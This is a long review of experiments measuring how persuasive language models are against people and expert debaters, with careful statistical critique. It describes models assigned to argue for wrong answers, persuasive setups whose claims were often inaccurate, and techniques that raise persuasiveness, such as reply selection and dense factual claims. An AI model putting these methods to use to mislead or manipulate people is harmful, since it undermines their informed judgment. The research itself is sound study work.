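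Larger models were more persuasive, but with sharply diminishing returns. Persuasion rose by an estimated 1.26 pp for each unit of the natural logarithm of a model's size, or about 2.9 pp for each tenfold increase, compared with an average effect of 5.8 pp. Most of this gain seems to reflect the failures of small models. Some wrote incoherent text or strayed from the issue, and these models often persuaded nobody. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for coherence and relevance, size no longer clearly predicted persuasion. The best models already had perfect scores on both, so there was little reason to expect still larger models to be much more persuasive. This analysis was not planned in advance, but it explains why models with 7 to 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) could match GPT-4, which was many times larger.

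The study also provides a rare estimate of how much persuasiveness varies between models and between individual messages. After allowing for model size, the true standard deviation was about 1 pp between models and 3.4 pp between messages, so persuasiveness depended more on the particular message than on the model that wrote it.

### GPT-4 in live debates

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether the comparison changes in conversation, where a speaker can respond to objections, unlike in a single message. They had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or one another. They randomly assigned the topic, the side each person argued and whether the opponent received the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Each debate lasted about ten minutes and had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion.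 Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

| Opponent | Odds of greater agreement with the opponent, compared with a human without personal data | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

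GPT-4 clearly beat the human baseline only when it had personal data. The experiment does not establish how much the data helped, because each version of GPT-4 debated only 150 people, too few to separate the two reliably. The original article reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the data than without it (P = 0.04), but that figure was a calculation error. In their *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) give the difference as 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6% and a P value of 0.07. The experiment is still good evidence that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than this human baseline.

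The human opponents were also a weak baseline. They were survey participants who argued for a randomly assigned side, received no reward for persuading anyone, and were themselves targets of persuasion. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, participants tended to move toward the side they had been told to argue. Defending a position for ten minutes may have strengthened their belief in it. Part of GPT-4's lead may therefore come from counteracting this tendency, which the human opponents on average failed to do.

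Salvi and his colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and the humans wrote longer texts, so GPT-4 did not win by writing more. Its arguments were more analytical, while people told more stories and expressed more support and trust.

### Odds ratios and changes in opinion

An 81% rise in odds is not an 81% rise in persuasion. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In this experiment the event is a final rating above a given point on the five-point scale, in the opponent's favour. How far an 81.2% rise in the odds changes the probability depends on where the probability starts:

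| Share above the point after debating a human | Share after an 81.2% rise in odds | Increase in pp | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.8% | 6.8 | 68% |
| 40% | 54.7% | 14.7 | 37% |
| 80% | 87.9% | 7.9 | 10% |

In the middle row, a share of 40% corresponds to odds of 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Multiplying by 1.812 gives odds of 1.21, which correspond to a share of 1.21/2.21, or 54.7%. The relative increase in the share is below 81% in every row and is small when most people already agree.

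Salvi and his colleagues also reported that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time when the two were not equally persuasive. This is the same result in another form, since odds of 1.812 to 1 equal a probability of 1.812/2.812, or 0.644. Gizmodo reported it as AI being "64.4% more persuasive", which is a different claim. Equally good opponents would each win 50% of the untied comparisons, so GPT-4 did 14.4 points better than an even contest. Its share of wins is lower when ties are counted. If half of the comparisons were ties, GPT-4 would win about 32% of all comparisons and the human about 18%.

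A simpler analysis in the same article gives the figure that is easiest to compare with other experiments. GPT-4 with personal data moved people 0.36 points further towards its side than human opponents did, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.60. On the 1-to-5 scale used, that is 9% of the range, or about 9 pp on a 0–100 scale. Salvi and his colleagues consider this analysis less suitable for a scale with only five possible answers, but it roughly indicates the size of the gap, which is considerable, though far below 81%.

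### Paying people to persuade

Human persuaders might do better against an AI system if they had something to gain. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders when a quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting, and paid quiz takers for correct answers. Each quiz had ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some quiz takers worked alone, while the others chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without being told which. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the correct or the incorrect answer.

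Quiz takers chose the answer Claude promoted 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. These percentages include people who would have chosen the answer anyway. The group that worked alone shows how much the persuaders changed:

| Persuader and aim | Correct answers | Change from working alone (pp) | Approximate persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | – | – |
| Claude, towards the correct answer | 82.4% | +12.2 | 41% |
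| Human, towards the correct answer | 78.0% | +7.8 | 26% |
| Claude, towards the incorrect answer | 55.1% | −15.1 | 22% |
| Human, towards the incorrect answer | 62.4% | −7.8 | 11% |

The last column divides each change by the share of answers that would have gone the other way without persuasion, 29.8% for truthful persuasion and 70.2% for deceptive persuasion. By this measure, Claude was about twice as effective when it told the truth. Its raw change was larger for deception because most people already knew the right answer, which left much more room to mislead them. Its advantage over human persuaders was still larger for deception, at nearly double their rate, than for truthful persuasion, at about one and a half times their rate.

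The bonus made the human persuaders a better baseline than unpaid ones, but not a strong one. They wrote about 14 words per question, while Claude wrote about 70. The rules also barred participants from searching the web, so a persuader who didn't know an answer had little to say, while Claude could draw on what it had learned in training. The contest therefore tested general knowledge and willingness to type as well as persuasive ability. Liu and colleagues tried to explain Claude's lead by examining features of its messages. Words of total certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely", were the most consistent predictor of compliance. The effect of message length was less clear. However, they did not randomise the style of the messages, so a confident tone may simply accompany something else that works.

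A follow-up with another language model, DeepSeek v3, found a weaker effect. Quiz takers followed its advice 62.6% of the time, compared with 59.3% for human persuaders on the same types of question, a difference that could be due to chance. DeepSeek was significantly better than people only at deception. Even this advantage is less certain than Claude's, because the human figures came from the first experiment and quiz takers were therefore not randomly assigned to DeepSeek or a human persuader.

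The advantage of both models shrank during the quiz. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about a point with each question, which leaves a lead of roughly 4 points by the tenth. The human persuaders stayed equally effective throughout. Most of the decline came when the models argued for wrong answers. After a quiz taker had confidently resisted one of Claude's deceptive arguments, compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5%, but similar experiences with human persuaders made no difference. People seem to have learned to distrust Claude. The drop could also occur because sceptical people are more likely both to resist an argument and to ignore later ones, but this seems less likely because one would then expect the same drop with human persuaders. Experiments with a single conversation may therefore measure an AI system when it is most persuasive, at least when it deceives.

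### Conversations with 19 models

The largest study of AI persuasion is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*. It reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100, exchanged between two and ten turns with a model that argued for an assigned position, and rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Because the study had no human persuaders, it can't show whether AI systems are more persuasive than people, but it does show how much an AI system's result depends on how it is set up.

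Both models were much more persuasive in conversation than in a single message. GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.9 percentage points with a 200-word message, and by 3.6 points more in conversation. GPT-4o gained 2.9 points from conversation. About 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. The 2024 finding that AI systems were about as persuasive as people came from single messages, so it might not hold for conversations.

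Hackenburg and colleagues compared several other changes, each with its own starting point:

| Change | Effect without it (pp) | Gain (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most promising reply, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computation in training (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
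| Choosing the most promising reply, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Personal information about the persuadee | 8.5 | 0.4 |

Post-training is the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned to predict text. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size and to differ only in post-training. The 3.5-point gain shows that post-training can matter a great deal, but OpenAI had not published what it changed, so the specific cause was unknown.

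The researchers also tried two methods of their own. Training open models (models anyone can download and modify) on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no clear effect on persuasion. The more effective method used a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the second model selected the best. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 to 9 percentage points, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group without the money to train a large model could therefore still build a persuasive model.

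Larger models were more persuasive when all of them had the same post-training. Among commercial models, whose post-training differed, there was no clear relationship between size and persuasiveness. Ten times more computation gave an estimated gain of 0.3 pp, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. Personal information helped very little, adding no more than 1 pp however it was used. This experiment was far larger than that of Salvi and colleagues, and its estimate is much more precise. It supports the view that GPT-4 succeeded in their debates more because of its general ability than because it knew its opponent's age and politics.

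The study's abstract reports that post-training and prompting increased persuasiveness by as much as 51% and 27%, respectively. These are percentages of an existing effect, and headlines about them are as easy to misread as those about odds. The 27% is an increase from 8.3 to 10.6 percentage points, which means the prompt added an average of about 2.3 points of agreement per conversation on a 100-point scale, not that it persuaded another 27 people in every hundred.

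### Facts, claims and accuracy

Each model received one of eight prompts. The basic prompt was only to be as persuasive as possible, and the others suggested strategies such as telling stories, appealing to the other person's moral values or presenting facts and evidence. The prompt to use facts worked best. "Deep canvassing", in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views, did worse than the basic prompt. This is nearly the reverse of Kalla and Broockman's result from door-to-door canvassing, where personal stories changed attitudes to immigrants and arguments alone did not. The studies measured different outcomes, and facts may matter more for opinions on policy than for feelings about a group of people, while a language model also has no experiences of its own to exchange.

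Prompts that produced more persuasion also produced more fact-checkable claims. The researchers call the number of these claims in a conversation "information density"; this report calls it "claim density". Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 percentage points more persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when asked for facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Differences in claim density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all conditions in the study, and 75% among commercial models.

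This is strong evidence that models which make many claims persuade well, but weaker evidence that the claims cause the persuasion. Researchers randomized the prompt, not the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence may also make a model sound more serious or answer objections more directly. With only eight prompts, the estimated correlation between claim density and persuasion is also imprecise, at 0.76 with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99.

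The more persuasive setups were usually less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings closely matched those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Overall, 81% of claims counted as accurate. But when asked for facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate only 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other prompts, and GPT-4.5's accuracy fell similarly. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one but about 13 percentage points less accurate.

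The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. A model that has to produce 25 claims in nine minutes may run out of good ones and start to make mistakes. In one condition, the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive than when asked for real facts. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test. In a more informative analysis, conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. In Anthropic's 2024 test, however, the most persuasive of the four prompts was the one that allowed a model to invent facts and sources. Invented evidence can be as detailed as the writer likes, and neither study separates the effect of a claim's falsehood from that of its detail.

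To estimate how persuasive an AI system could be under the most favourable conditions, the researchers selected the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive. These moved people by 15.9 pp on average, compared with 9.4 pp across the study, and moved those who initially disagreed by 26.5 pp. They contained an average of 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. This amounts to between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average conversation.

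They suggested from these results that AI systems could surpass even elite human persuaders, because no person can produce information so quickly. The experiment included no human persuaders, so it could not test this. Hackenburg and colleagues tested it in 2026 with champion debaters and professional canvassers.

### Averages across studies

Pooled studies show almost no difference in persuasiveness between AI systems and people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combines 12 comparisons from seven studies, with 17,422 participants. The average advantage of AI systems was 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 30, that is 0.6 points, with an interval from about −1.4 to 2.8. Huang and Wang also found AI about as persuasive as people overall in an earlier meta-analysis, but they published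 it in 2023, before the live debates with GPT-4 and Claude.

The average is near zero, but about 76% of the variation between the 12 results reflects real differences rather than sampling noise. This percentage and the width of the interval imply that the true gaps between AI systems and people have a standard deviation of roughly 0.11, or about 3 pp on the same scale. If these gaps follow a bell curve, people would be more persuasive in about four comparisons out of ten, sometimes by several points, and AI systems would be more persuasive in the rest.

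The studies compared AI systems with very different human persuaders. One compared GPT-3 with existing propaganda, and another compared it with messages from a public health agency. Others used policy messages by members of the public, the debaters in Salvi's study, or the paid persuaders in an earlier version of Liu and colleagues' experiment. Some persuaders wrote a single message of under 200 words, and others held a conversation. The average depends on this mixture, and would change if researchers had run more studies with weak opponents or more with strong ones. It also combines models several generations apart, from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. People tended to do better in the earliest studies, and the average moved towards zero as newer studies were added.

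The meta-analysis tests whether the variation in results can be explained by the model, the subject and whether the persuader and the person being persuaded could talk. Each factor predicted little on its own. Together, they explained 82% of the real variation, and conversation favoured AI systems by about half a standard deviation. This is weak evidence, because the 12 comparisons contain only seven different combinations of model, subject and format, and the analysis estimates six numbers from them, so it could fit almost any set of results. It also finds GPT-3 more persuasive relative to people than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The meta-analysis warns that the combined result may be overfitted.

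The experiments with 19 models provide far better evidence that conversation helps AI systems persuade, because participants were randomly assigned to read a message or have a conversation. The experiments don't show that conversation helps AI systems more than it helps people. A fair test of that would also need human persuaders in both formats.

### Believing that the partner is a machine

People may respond differently to an AI system because of what they believe about it, and in a live comparison this effect is hard to separate from the effect of the quality of its arguments. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, about three-quarters of those who faced GPT-4 realised that it was an AI system, while those who faced a person did no better than chance at identifying their opponent as human.

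Participants who thought they had debated a machine also had 37% higher odds of moving further towards their opponent's position than those who thought they had debated a person. This could mean that people concede more easily to a machine, perhaps because losing to it is less embarrassing. But participants stated their belief after the debate, so they may instead have taken a good argument as a sign that their opponent was a machine. Adjusting for the belief lowered GPT-4's advantage in the odds only from 81% to 70%, but this adjustment is not very reliable because the debate itself may have influenced the belief.

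Experimenters can separate the effect of people's beliefs about a persuader from the effect of its arguments by using the same kind of persuader and changing only the label. Geoff Tomaino and S. Jung did this in experiments that Tomaino (2026) describes in *From People to Prompts*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise, with a partner who took the opposite view. A language model wrote all of the partner's replies, but the researchers told some participants that the partner was a chatbot and others that it was another participant.

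People who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino attributes this to people's belief that AI systems can't be persuaded. In preliminary studies, participants said AI has no real opinions, or has opinions fixed by its programming, so they may have seen little point in arguing.

The comparison of labels is good evidence that the belief itself increased persuasion. The explanation is less certain, because the researchers randomised the label but not how much people argued. Someone already partly convinced by the first reply would also argue less. Although one model wrote all the replies, the two groups read different text because the model responded to what each person said. For someone who objected often, answers to those objections would have taken up more of the conversation.

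Other evidence suggests that the label is not always an advantage. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) found AI systems about as persuasive as people in Hebrew conversations on controversial topics, even when participants knew whether their partner was a person or an AI system. People may have more reason to argue with a machine about controversial topics than about exercise. In the quiz, participants knew only that their partner might be an AI system, and with experience they became more suspicious of the models rather than more compliant.

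Hiding whether the persuader is a person or an AI system does not fully remove the effect of knowing, because many people will guess from the writing style. If three-quarters of the people facing an AI system recognise it, and recognition alone adds 2 percentage points to the persuasive effect, the system gains 1.5 points that it would lose if its style did not give it away. An experiment can estimate this gain by telling some persuadees in both groups that their partner is a person and others that it is a machine, regardless of which is true.

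## The experiments comparing AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers

Few of the human persuaders in other experiments had any training, much to gain or time to prepare. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited stronger opponents, including world champion debaters and professional canvassers, for four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. Across the four, 6,923 persuadees held 18,978 conversations. The researchers preregistered all four experiments, publishing their plans before collecting data. In the title of the paper's first version, from June 2026, they claimed that AI systems out-persuade expert humans. In the revised version, they limit the claim to text-based dialogue and add a follow-up from September.

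### Live matching and the control group

Persuadees came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. When one arrived, software randomly assigned them to an AI system, a human persuader or the control group's neutral chat. Human persuaders had to be online at the same time as persuadees, so the researchers opened the experiments for four hours a day. All groups shared these hours, which kept them comparable, since people who take surveys at different times of day may differ.

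The first three experiments covered ten British policy proposals, each stated with a drawback. One was that the UK should keep the monarchy even though taxpayers fund it and nobody elects the head of state. Others concerned assisted suicide, the state pension age and a peace deal in which Ukraine gives up territory. Persuadees answered three questions about the proposal on 0–100 scales before and after the conversation. Their attitude was the average of the three answers. The two sides alternated turns, and persuadees could leave after the second turn. The median conversation had seven turns.

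The AI systems were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though not all took part in every experiment. In the policy conversations, each model had instructions to supply facts and evidence, the strategy that had worked best in the 2025 experiments with 19 models.

Between 3.5% and 5.0% of matched persuadees in each experiment left before giving their final answers. In the first two experiments, fewer people left the AI and control groups than the human groups, which could have distorted the comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues checked this with Lee bounds, a method for comparing the groups under the worst-case assumption about the extra people who stayed. For example, if 2% more people stayed with AI systems than with human persuaders, the researchers would remove the 2% of AI conversations with the most favourable outcomes. This would lower the AI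 average by about 1 point if outcomes had a standard deviation of 20 points. In the actual experiments, AI's lead remained above zero under the worst-case assumption.

### Five groups of human persuaders

The random laypeople were ordinary Prolific users. The selected laypeople had won a separate four-round persuasion tournament on the same site. The 56 elite debaters included four world champions and eleven continental champions. For the second experiment, debaters received a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI system that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the AI system would have said at key moments. The 19 professional canvassers worked for a British firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

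Preparation and pay also differed between the groups. The experts could choose their issues, research them in advance and practise for hours in live sessions. They competed for £1,000 bonuses. The canvassers received the issues a week ahead, earned £140 an hour and competed for the same pool of prizes as the selected laypeople.

| Persuaders | Effect compared with control (pp) | AI's lead (pp, approximate) |
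|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.5 |
| Coached elite debaters | 9.7 | 3.1 |

The lead over the canvassers comes from the third experiment and has a 95% interval from 4.3 to 7.5 percentage points. Adding this lead to the canvassers' effect gives an AI effect of about 12.8 points. The other leads in the table are that figure minus each group's effect, which is a reasonable approximation because the estimates differed little between experiments.

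The interval for the canvassers implies a standard error of about 0.8 points. If the error for coached debaters is similar, AI's lead over them, the smallest in the table, is still nearly four standard errors above zero. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain AI's advantage over any of the five groups. The AI figure averages several models. Claude Opus 4.6 consistently did best, so its lead was larger than the average.

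Surprisingly, the canvassers did about as well as the winners of an online tournament, and apparently a little worse than the debaters, despite having had thousands of professional conversations. One possible explanation is that canvassing skill depends on things a text chat removes, such as tone of voice and a sense of when to stop. Another is that canvassers mostly practise asking for money or support, and had less experience of arguing about the pension age.

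Coached debaters did 1.4 points better than uncoached ones. If each group had about 1,000 conversations, as the researchers planned, that difference has a standard error of about 0.9 points and could be due to chance. The debaters also had more experience of the task by the second experiment, which may explain part of the gain. Even if coaching caused the whole gain, it removed less than a third of AI's lead.

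### An AI system held to human speed

Unlike a person, an AI system can write a long, well-sourced reply in seconds. The second experiment tested how much this matters by limiting the AI system's throughput, the amount of text a persuader delivers in a given time. The limits, 51 words per message and 92 seconds per reply, came from the elite debaters in the first experiment. At that rate, seven replies contain about 360 words and keep the persuadee waiting for nearly 11 minutes.

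Delaying the replies was easy, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely, some writing too much and others too little. The researchers therefore corrected the average over time. If p is the share of the data already collected, M is the average message length so far and E is the debaters' average, the next target is

target = (E − p × M)/(1 − p)

If the models have averaged 60 words halfway through the experiment, the target for the second half is (51 − 30)/0.5 = 42 words, which brings the overall average back to 51.

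Under these limits, the AI system and the coached debaters were about equally persuasive, though with a standard error of 0.8 or 0.9 points, the true difference could be nearly two points in either direction. Without the limits, the AI system led the same debaters by about three points, so throughput probably explains most of that lead.

The champions also needed coaching to tie with the limited AI system. If that system had an effect of about 9.7 points, it was at least as persuasive as uncoached champions writing at the same speed. Restricting its throughput therefore removed its advantage over coached champions but did not make it a mediocre persuader.

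The experiment doesn't separate the effect of message length from the effect of the delay between messages. Shorter messages contain less information, while a 92-second wait may bore the persuadee or make them lose track of the conversation. The limits also made the AI system seem more human, by 7.5 points on a 100-point scale. This could also have made it less persuasive, since people in Tomaino's experiments changed their minds more when they believed their partner was a chatbot.

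Other ratings suggest that information mattered most. Persuadees rated the limited AI system about 11.8 points lower on both the strength of its arguments and how much they learned from it, but only 6 or 7 points lower on how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was. Ratings are a poor guide to which message persuades, but they are a reasonable way to check what persuadees noticed here.

### Claim density and its limits as an explanation

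Hackenburg and colleagues used software to extract every fact-checkable claim from the persuaders' messages and check it through web searches. Unrestricted AI systems made about 37 claims per conversation, and the limited version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the logarithm of the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between groups (R² = 0.89).

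The relationship is too strong to attribute easily to chance, even with only 13 data points. If the groups were a random sample, a 95% interval for R-squared would run from about 0.67 to 0.97. The R-squared for human groups alone is also 0.89, but it is much less certain because the first two experiments had only four classes of human persuader. Four unrelated pairs of numbers would produce an R-squared at least that high about 6% of the time.

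If the number of claims explains AI's lead, people and AI systems that make the same number of claims should be equally persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by adjusting for the number of claims. After the adjustment, human persuaders were 0.9 points less persuasive than unrestricted AI systems (interval from 3.0 points less to 1.1 points more). When the researchers included the limited AI system, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive (interval from 0.1 points less to 3.0 points more). Both results are compatible with no difference. But the first interval also includes an AI advantage of 3 points, which is as large as AI's whole lead over coached debaters.

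As in the 2025 experiments, nobody assigned the number of claims at random, so the adjustment can't establish that making more claims increases persuasion. A debater who knows a subject well makes more claims than a layperson, but probably also chooses more relevant ones and organises them better.

The throughput limits are better evidence because the researchers did assign them at random. However, the limits changed several things at once, and their effect was smaller than the earlier research would suggest. In the 2025 experiments, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 percentage points more persuasion. At that rate, removing 25 claims should have reduced the AI system's persuasive effect by about 7.5 points, but it seems to have fallen by only about 3. Diminishing returns could explain this, since a persuadee is probably persuaded less by the thirtieth fact than by the third. The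 earlier relationship may also have been only partly causal.

A direct test would give AI systems the same message length and delay but randomly vary how many claims they make, filling the remaining space with questions, stories or explanations. If claims are the cause, persuasion should rise with their number.

Some models made claims that were more accurate on average than those of the human persuaders, while other models' claims were far less accurate. Hearing many claims can therefore leave a persuadee better or worse informed, depending on the model.

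### Differences between individual persuaders

A few people could be more persuasive than AI even if their group's average is lower, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of each human persuader. None of the estimates was higher than AI's. They also estimated that the standard deviation of true effects within the human groups was about 0.7 points. If that is right and true effects follow a bell curve, AI's 4.5-point lead over elite debaters is more than six standard deviations, and practically no debater would match AI.

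The individual estimates add little to this conclusion. Most persuaders held too few conversations for an accurate score, so their estimates are shrunk heavily toward the group average. If a debater held 18 conversations and the outcomes of individual conversations have a standard deviation of 20 points, the score's reliability is only about 0.02. A debater whose raw score was 20 points above the group average would then receive an estimate just 0.4 points above it. With so much shrinkage, no debater's estimate could realistically have exceeded AI's.

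Without shrinkage, a debater's score after 18 conversations has a standard error of about 4.7 points. If a debater's true effect were 5 points greater than AI's, a one-sided test would therefore detect the difference less than 30% of the time.

The spread is therefore the more important figure, and it is uncertain. Suppose 250 persuaders hold 16 conversations each, roughly the scale of the first two experiments. Sampling noise then gives their scores a variance of 25, and a true spread of 0.7 points adds about 0.5. The standard error of the scores' variance is about 2.3, so an estimate of 0.7 points is compatible with a true spread from zero to about 2 points.

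The laypeople selected by the tournament were 2.5 points more persuasive than the random group, which is a reason to suspect that the spread is larger than 0.7. The expected gain from selecting people by their scores follows the same formula as the gain from testing advertisements and broadcasting the winner, except that it uses the average lead of everyone selected (about 2.06 standard deviations for the best 5% of entrants) instead of the lead of the single top scorer. The table shows the expected gain if entrants hold 20 conversations each, and if the tournament measures their ability without error.

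| True spread between people (pp) | Gain with 20 conversations each (pp) | Gain with perfect measurement (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.8 | 1.4 | 3.7 |

With a spread of 0.7, even a perfect tournament of this kind would produce little more than half of the observed gap. Selection alone could produce the whole gap only if the tournament identified roughly the best one person in 2,000 without error. So either ordinary people differ more than the pooled estimate suggests, or something other than selection made the winners more persuasive.

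Incentives and practice may have contributed to the gap, since the selected group competed for larger prizes and had already been through four rounds of persuading strangers. Chance may also have widened it, since with about 1,000 conversations per group, its 95% interval would run from roughly 0.7 to 4.3 points. The experiment can't separate the effects of selection, incentives and practice because the selected group differed from the random one in all three. Giving a random half of the unselected laypeople the same prizes and practice would have shown how much selection contributed.

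The estimates for separate classes support the suspicion that the spread is larger, at least for some people. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated what share of each class would be more persuasive than AI. The largest share was 0.09%, for selected laypeople. On a bell curve, 0.09% of people lie more than 3.1 standard deviations above the average. AI's lead over this group was about 5.6 points, so the estimated standard deviation of their true effects must have been about 1.8 points.

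For elite debaters, the statistical model estimated a spread of exactly zero, so the researchers used the pooled value of 0.7 instead. Champions could still differ in persuasiveness. If 56 debaters with 18 conversations each had a true spread of 1.5 points, sampling noise would produce an estimate of zero about 30% of the time.

If debaters had the spread estimated for selected laypeople, 1.8 points, about one elite debater in 160 and one coached debater in 23 would be more persuasive than the average AI system. A few people in the experiments may therefore have matched AI, though no one could identify them. The evidence is thus weaker for the claim that no human expert can match AI than for the claim that AI beats experts on average.

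### Real-money donations

The fourth experiment measured charitable donations. Hackenburg and colleagues worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected £824,297 from 22,583 donors for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Persuadees talked to one of 18 canvassers recruited from the firm, to Claude Opus 4.6, or to an AI system about a neutral topic. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The median conversation lasted ten minutes.

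Claude had instructions to explain what an individual donation achieves, a strategy that had worked in earlier research on political action. It raised the share of the bonus that people donated by 21.3 percentage points compared with the control group, or about 21 pence per person. The canvassers raised it by 6.6 points. These figures are from the revised version of the paper; the first version gave 17.2 and 6.4. Both versions report the same total number of conversations, which suggests that the figures changed because of the analysis rather than new data.

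AI's lead was clear in both versions. In the first, it was 10.8 points, with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1. The claim that AI was more than three times as effective is less certain because the canvassers' effect was estimated so imprecisely, with an interval from zero to 12.8 points in the first version. An AI effect of 21.3 points would be more than ten times as large as a true canvasser effect of 2 points, but less than twice as large as one of 12 points.

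According to the first version, AI increased the share of people who gave anything by 6.0 points more than the canvassers did. It also increased the average gift among donors by 12.9 points. The first figure compares randomly assigned groups, but the second compares only the people in them who donated. These two sets of donors may differ in generosity because AI persuaded some people to give who would have given nothing to a canvasser.

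Persuadees also rated their partner on 14 items covering seven ways of encouraging donations, such as helping people plan their gift or making them anticipate regret. Claude scored higher on every item, though its instructions mentioned only one of the seven. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is better at a wide range of techniques, but people who liked the conversation could equally have given high marks for everything. One of the largest differences was on planning, for which Claude had no instructions. The ratings can't show whether planning affected donations.

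Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, argues that the experiment overstates its result because a decision about a fraction of a pound may not resemble a real decision to donate. The objection is fair, since AppcoUK's earlier donors gave an average of about £36.50 each from their own money, while persuadees were dividing a bonus they had just received. The experiment is still a better test than a survey question because persuadees could keep whatever they didn't donate, but canvassers skilled at securing larger gifts had no opportunity to show that skill.

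### Attitudes five to ten months later

In the September follow-up, earlier persuadees reported their attitudes again, five to ten months after their conversations. Immediately after the conversations, AI's effect was about 12.8 percentage points, and the human groups' effects ranged from 4.7 to 9.7. By the follow-up, the effect was 1.9 points for AI and 0.4 for human persuaders. AI retained about 15% of its initial effect, and humans retained less than 10%.

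This suggests that AI's effect fades greatly but may not disappear. A remainder of 15% is plausible given earlier results. About 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month in the 2025 experiments. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that David Rand, who worked on those experiments and on a related study of voters, put the share after a month at about half in Britain and a third in the United States. If an effect fell to 40% of its level each month, only 1% would remain after five months. A remainder of 15% would mean that most of the loss happens early and that the rest of the effect fades more slowly.

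The comparison between AI and humans is harder to interpret. If human effects had faded in the same proportion as AI's, roughly 1 point would have remained, which is close to the observed 0.4. More of AI's effect may therefore have remained only because its initial effect was larger, so the result doesn't show that AI persuasion is more durable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.5 points, a study needs about 2,800 answers in each group if the unexplained standard deviation is 20 points. It needs more if it measures attitudes several months later, because other influences on them accumulate.

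Hackenburg and his colleagues did not preregister the follow-up, so they could make more decisions about the analysis after seeing the data. People who answer a survey months later may also differ from those who don't. If people who remembered their conversation fondly were more likely to return, the follow-up would overstate how much of the persuasive effect remained.

Face-to-face canvassing has left effects of similar size. In Kalla and Broockman's experiments, conversations that included personal stories still had an effect of roughly 2.4 points after four months. The issues and measures differed, so this result can't show that canvassers have a larger lasting effect than AI. But an immediate lead in a text chat is weak evidence of which kind of conversation will still influence people a year later.

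### Objections to the comparison

The main limitation is that everyone had to type. Many canvassers, salespeople and politicians persuade by speaking, and listeners can see their faces or hear that they mean what they say. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that humans might do better in speech, but argue that video has only a small advantage over text for political messages. They also cite an experiment by Santoro and colleagues in which adding careful, nonjudgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

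Those studies reduce the concern about rapport, but they don't address how quickly each side can deliver information. Debaters typed about 33 words a minute including thinking time, while people commonly speak at around 150. An AI system that speaks must keep to a pace the listener can follow. If AI's lead comes mainly from delivering more information, switching from text to speech should shrink it, even if a friendly voice adds nothing. AI might keep part of its lead because it can recall relevant facts without hesitating. An experiment with live voice conversations could show how much of the lead remains.

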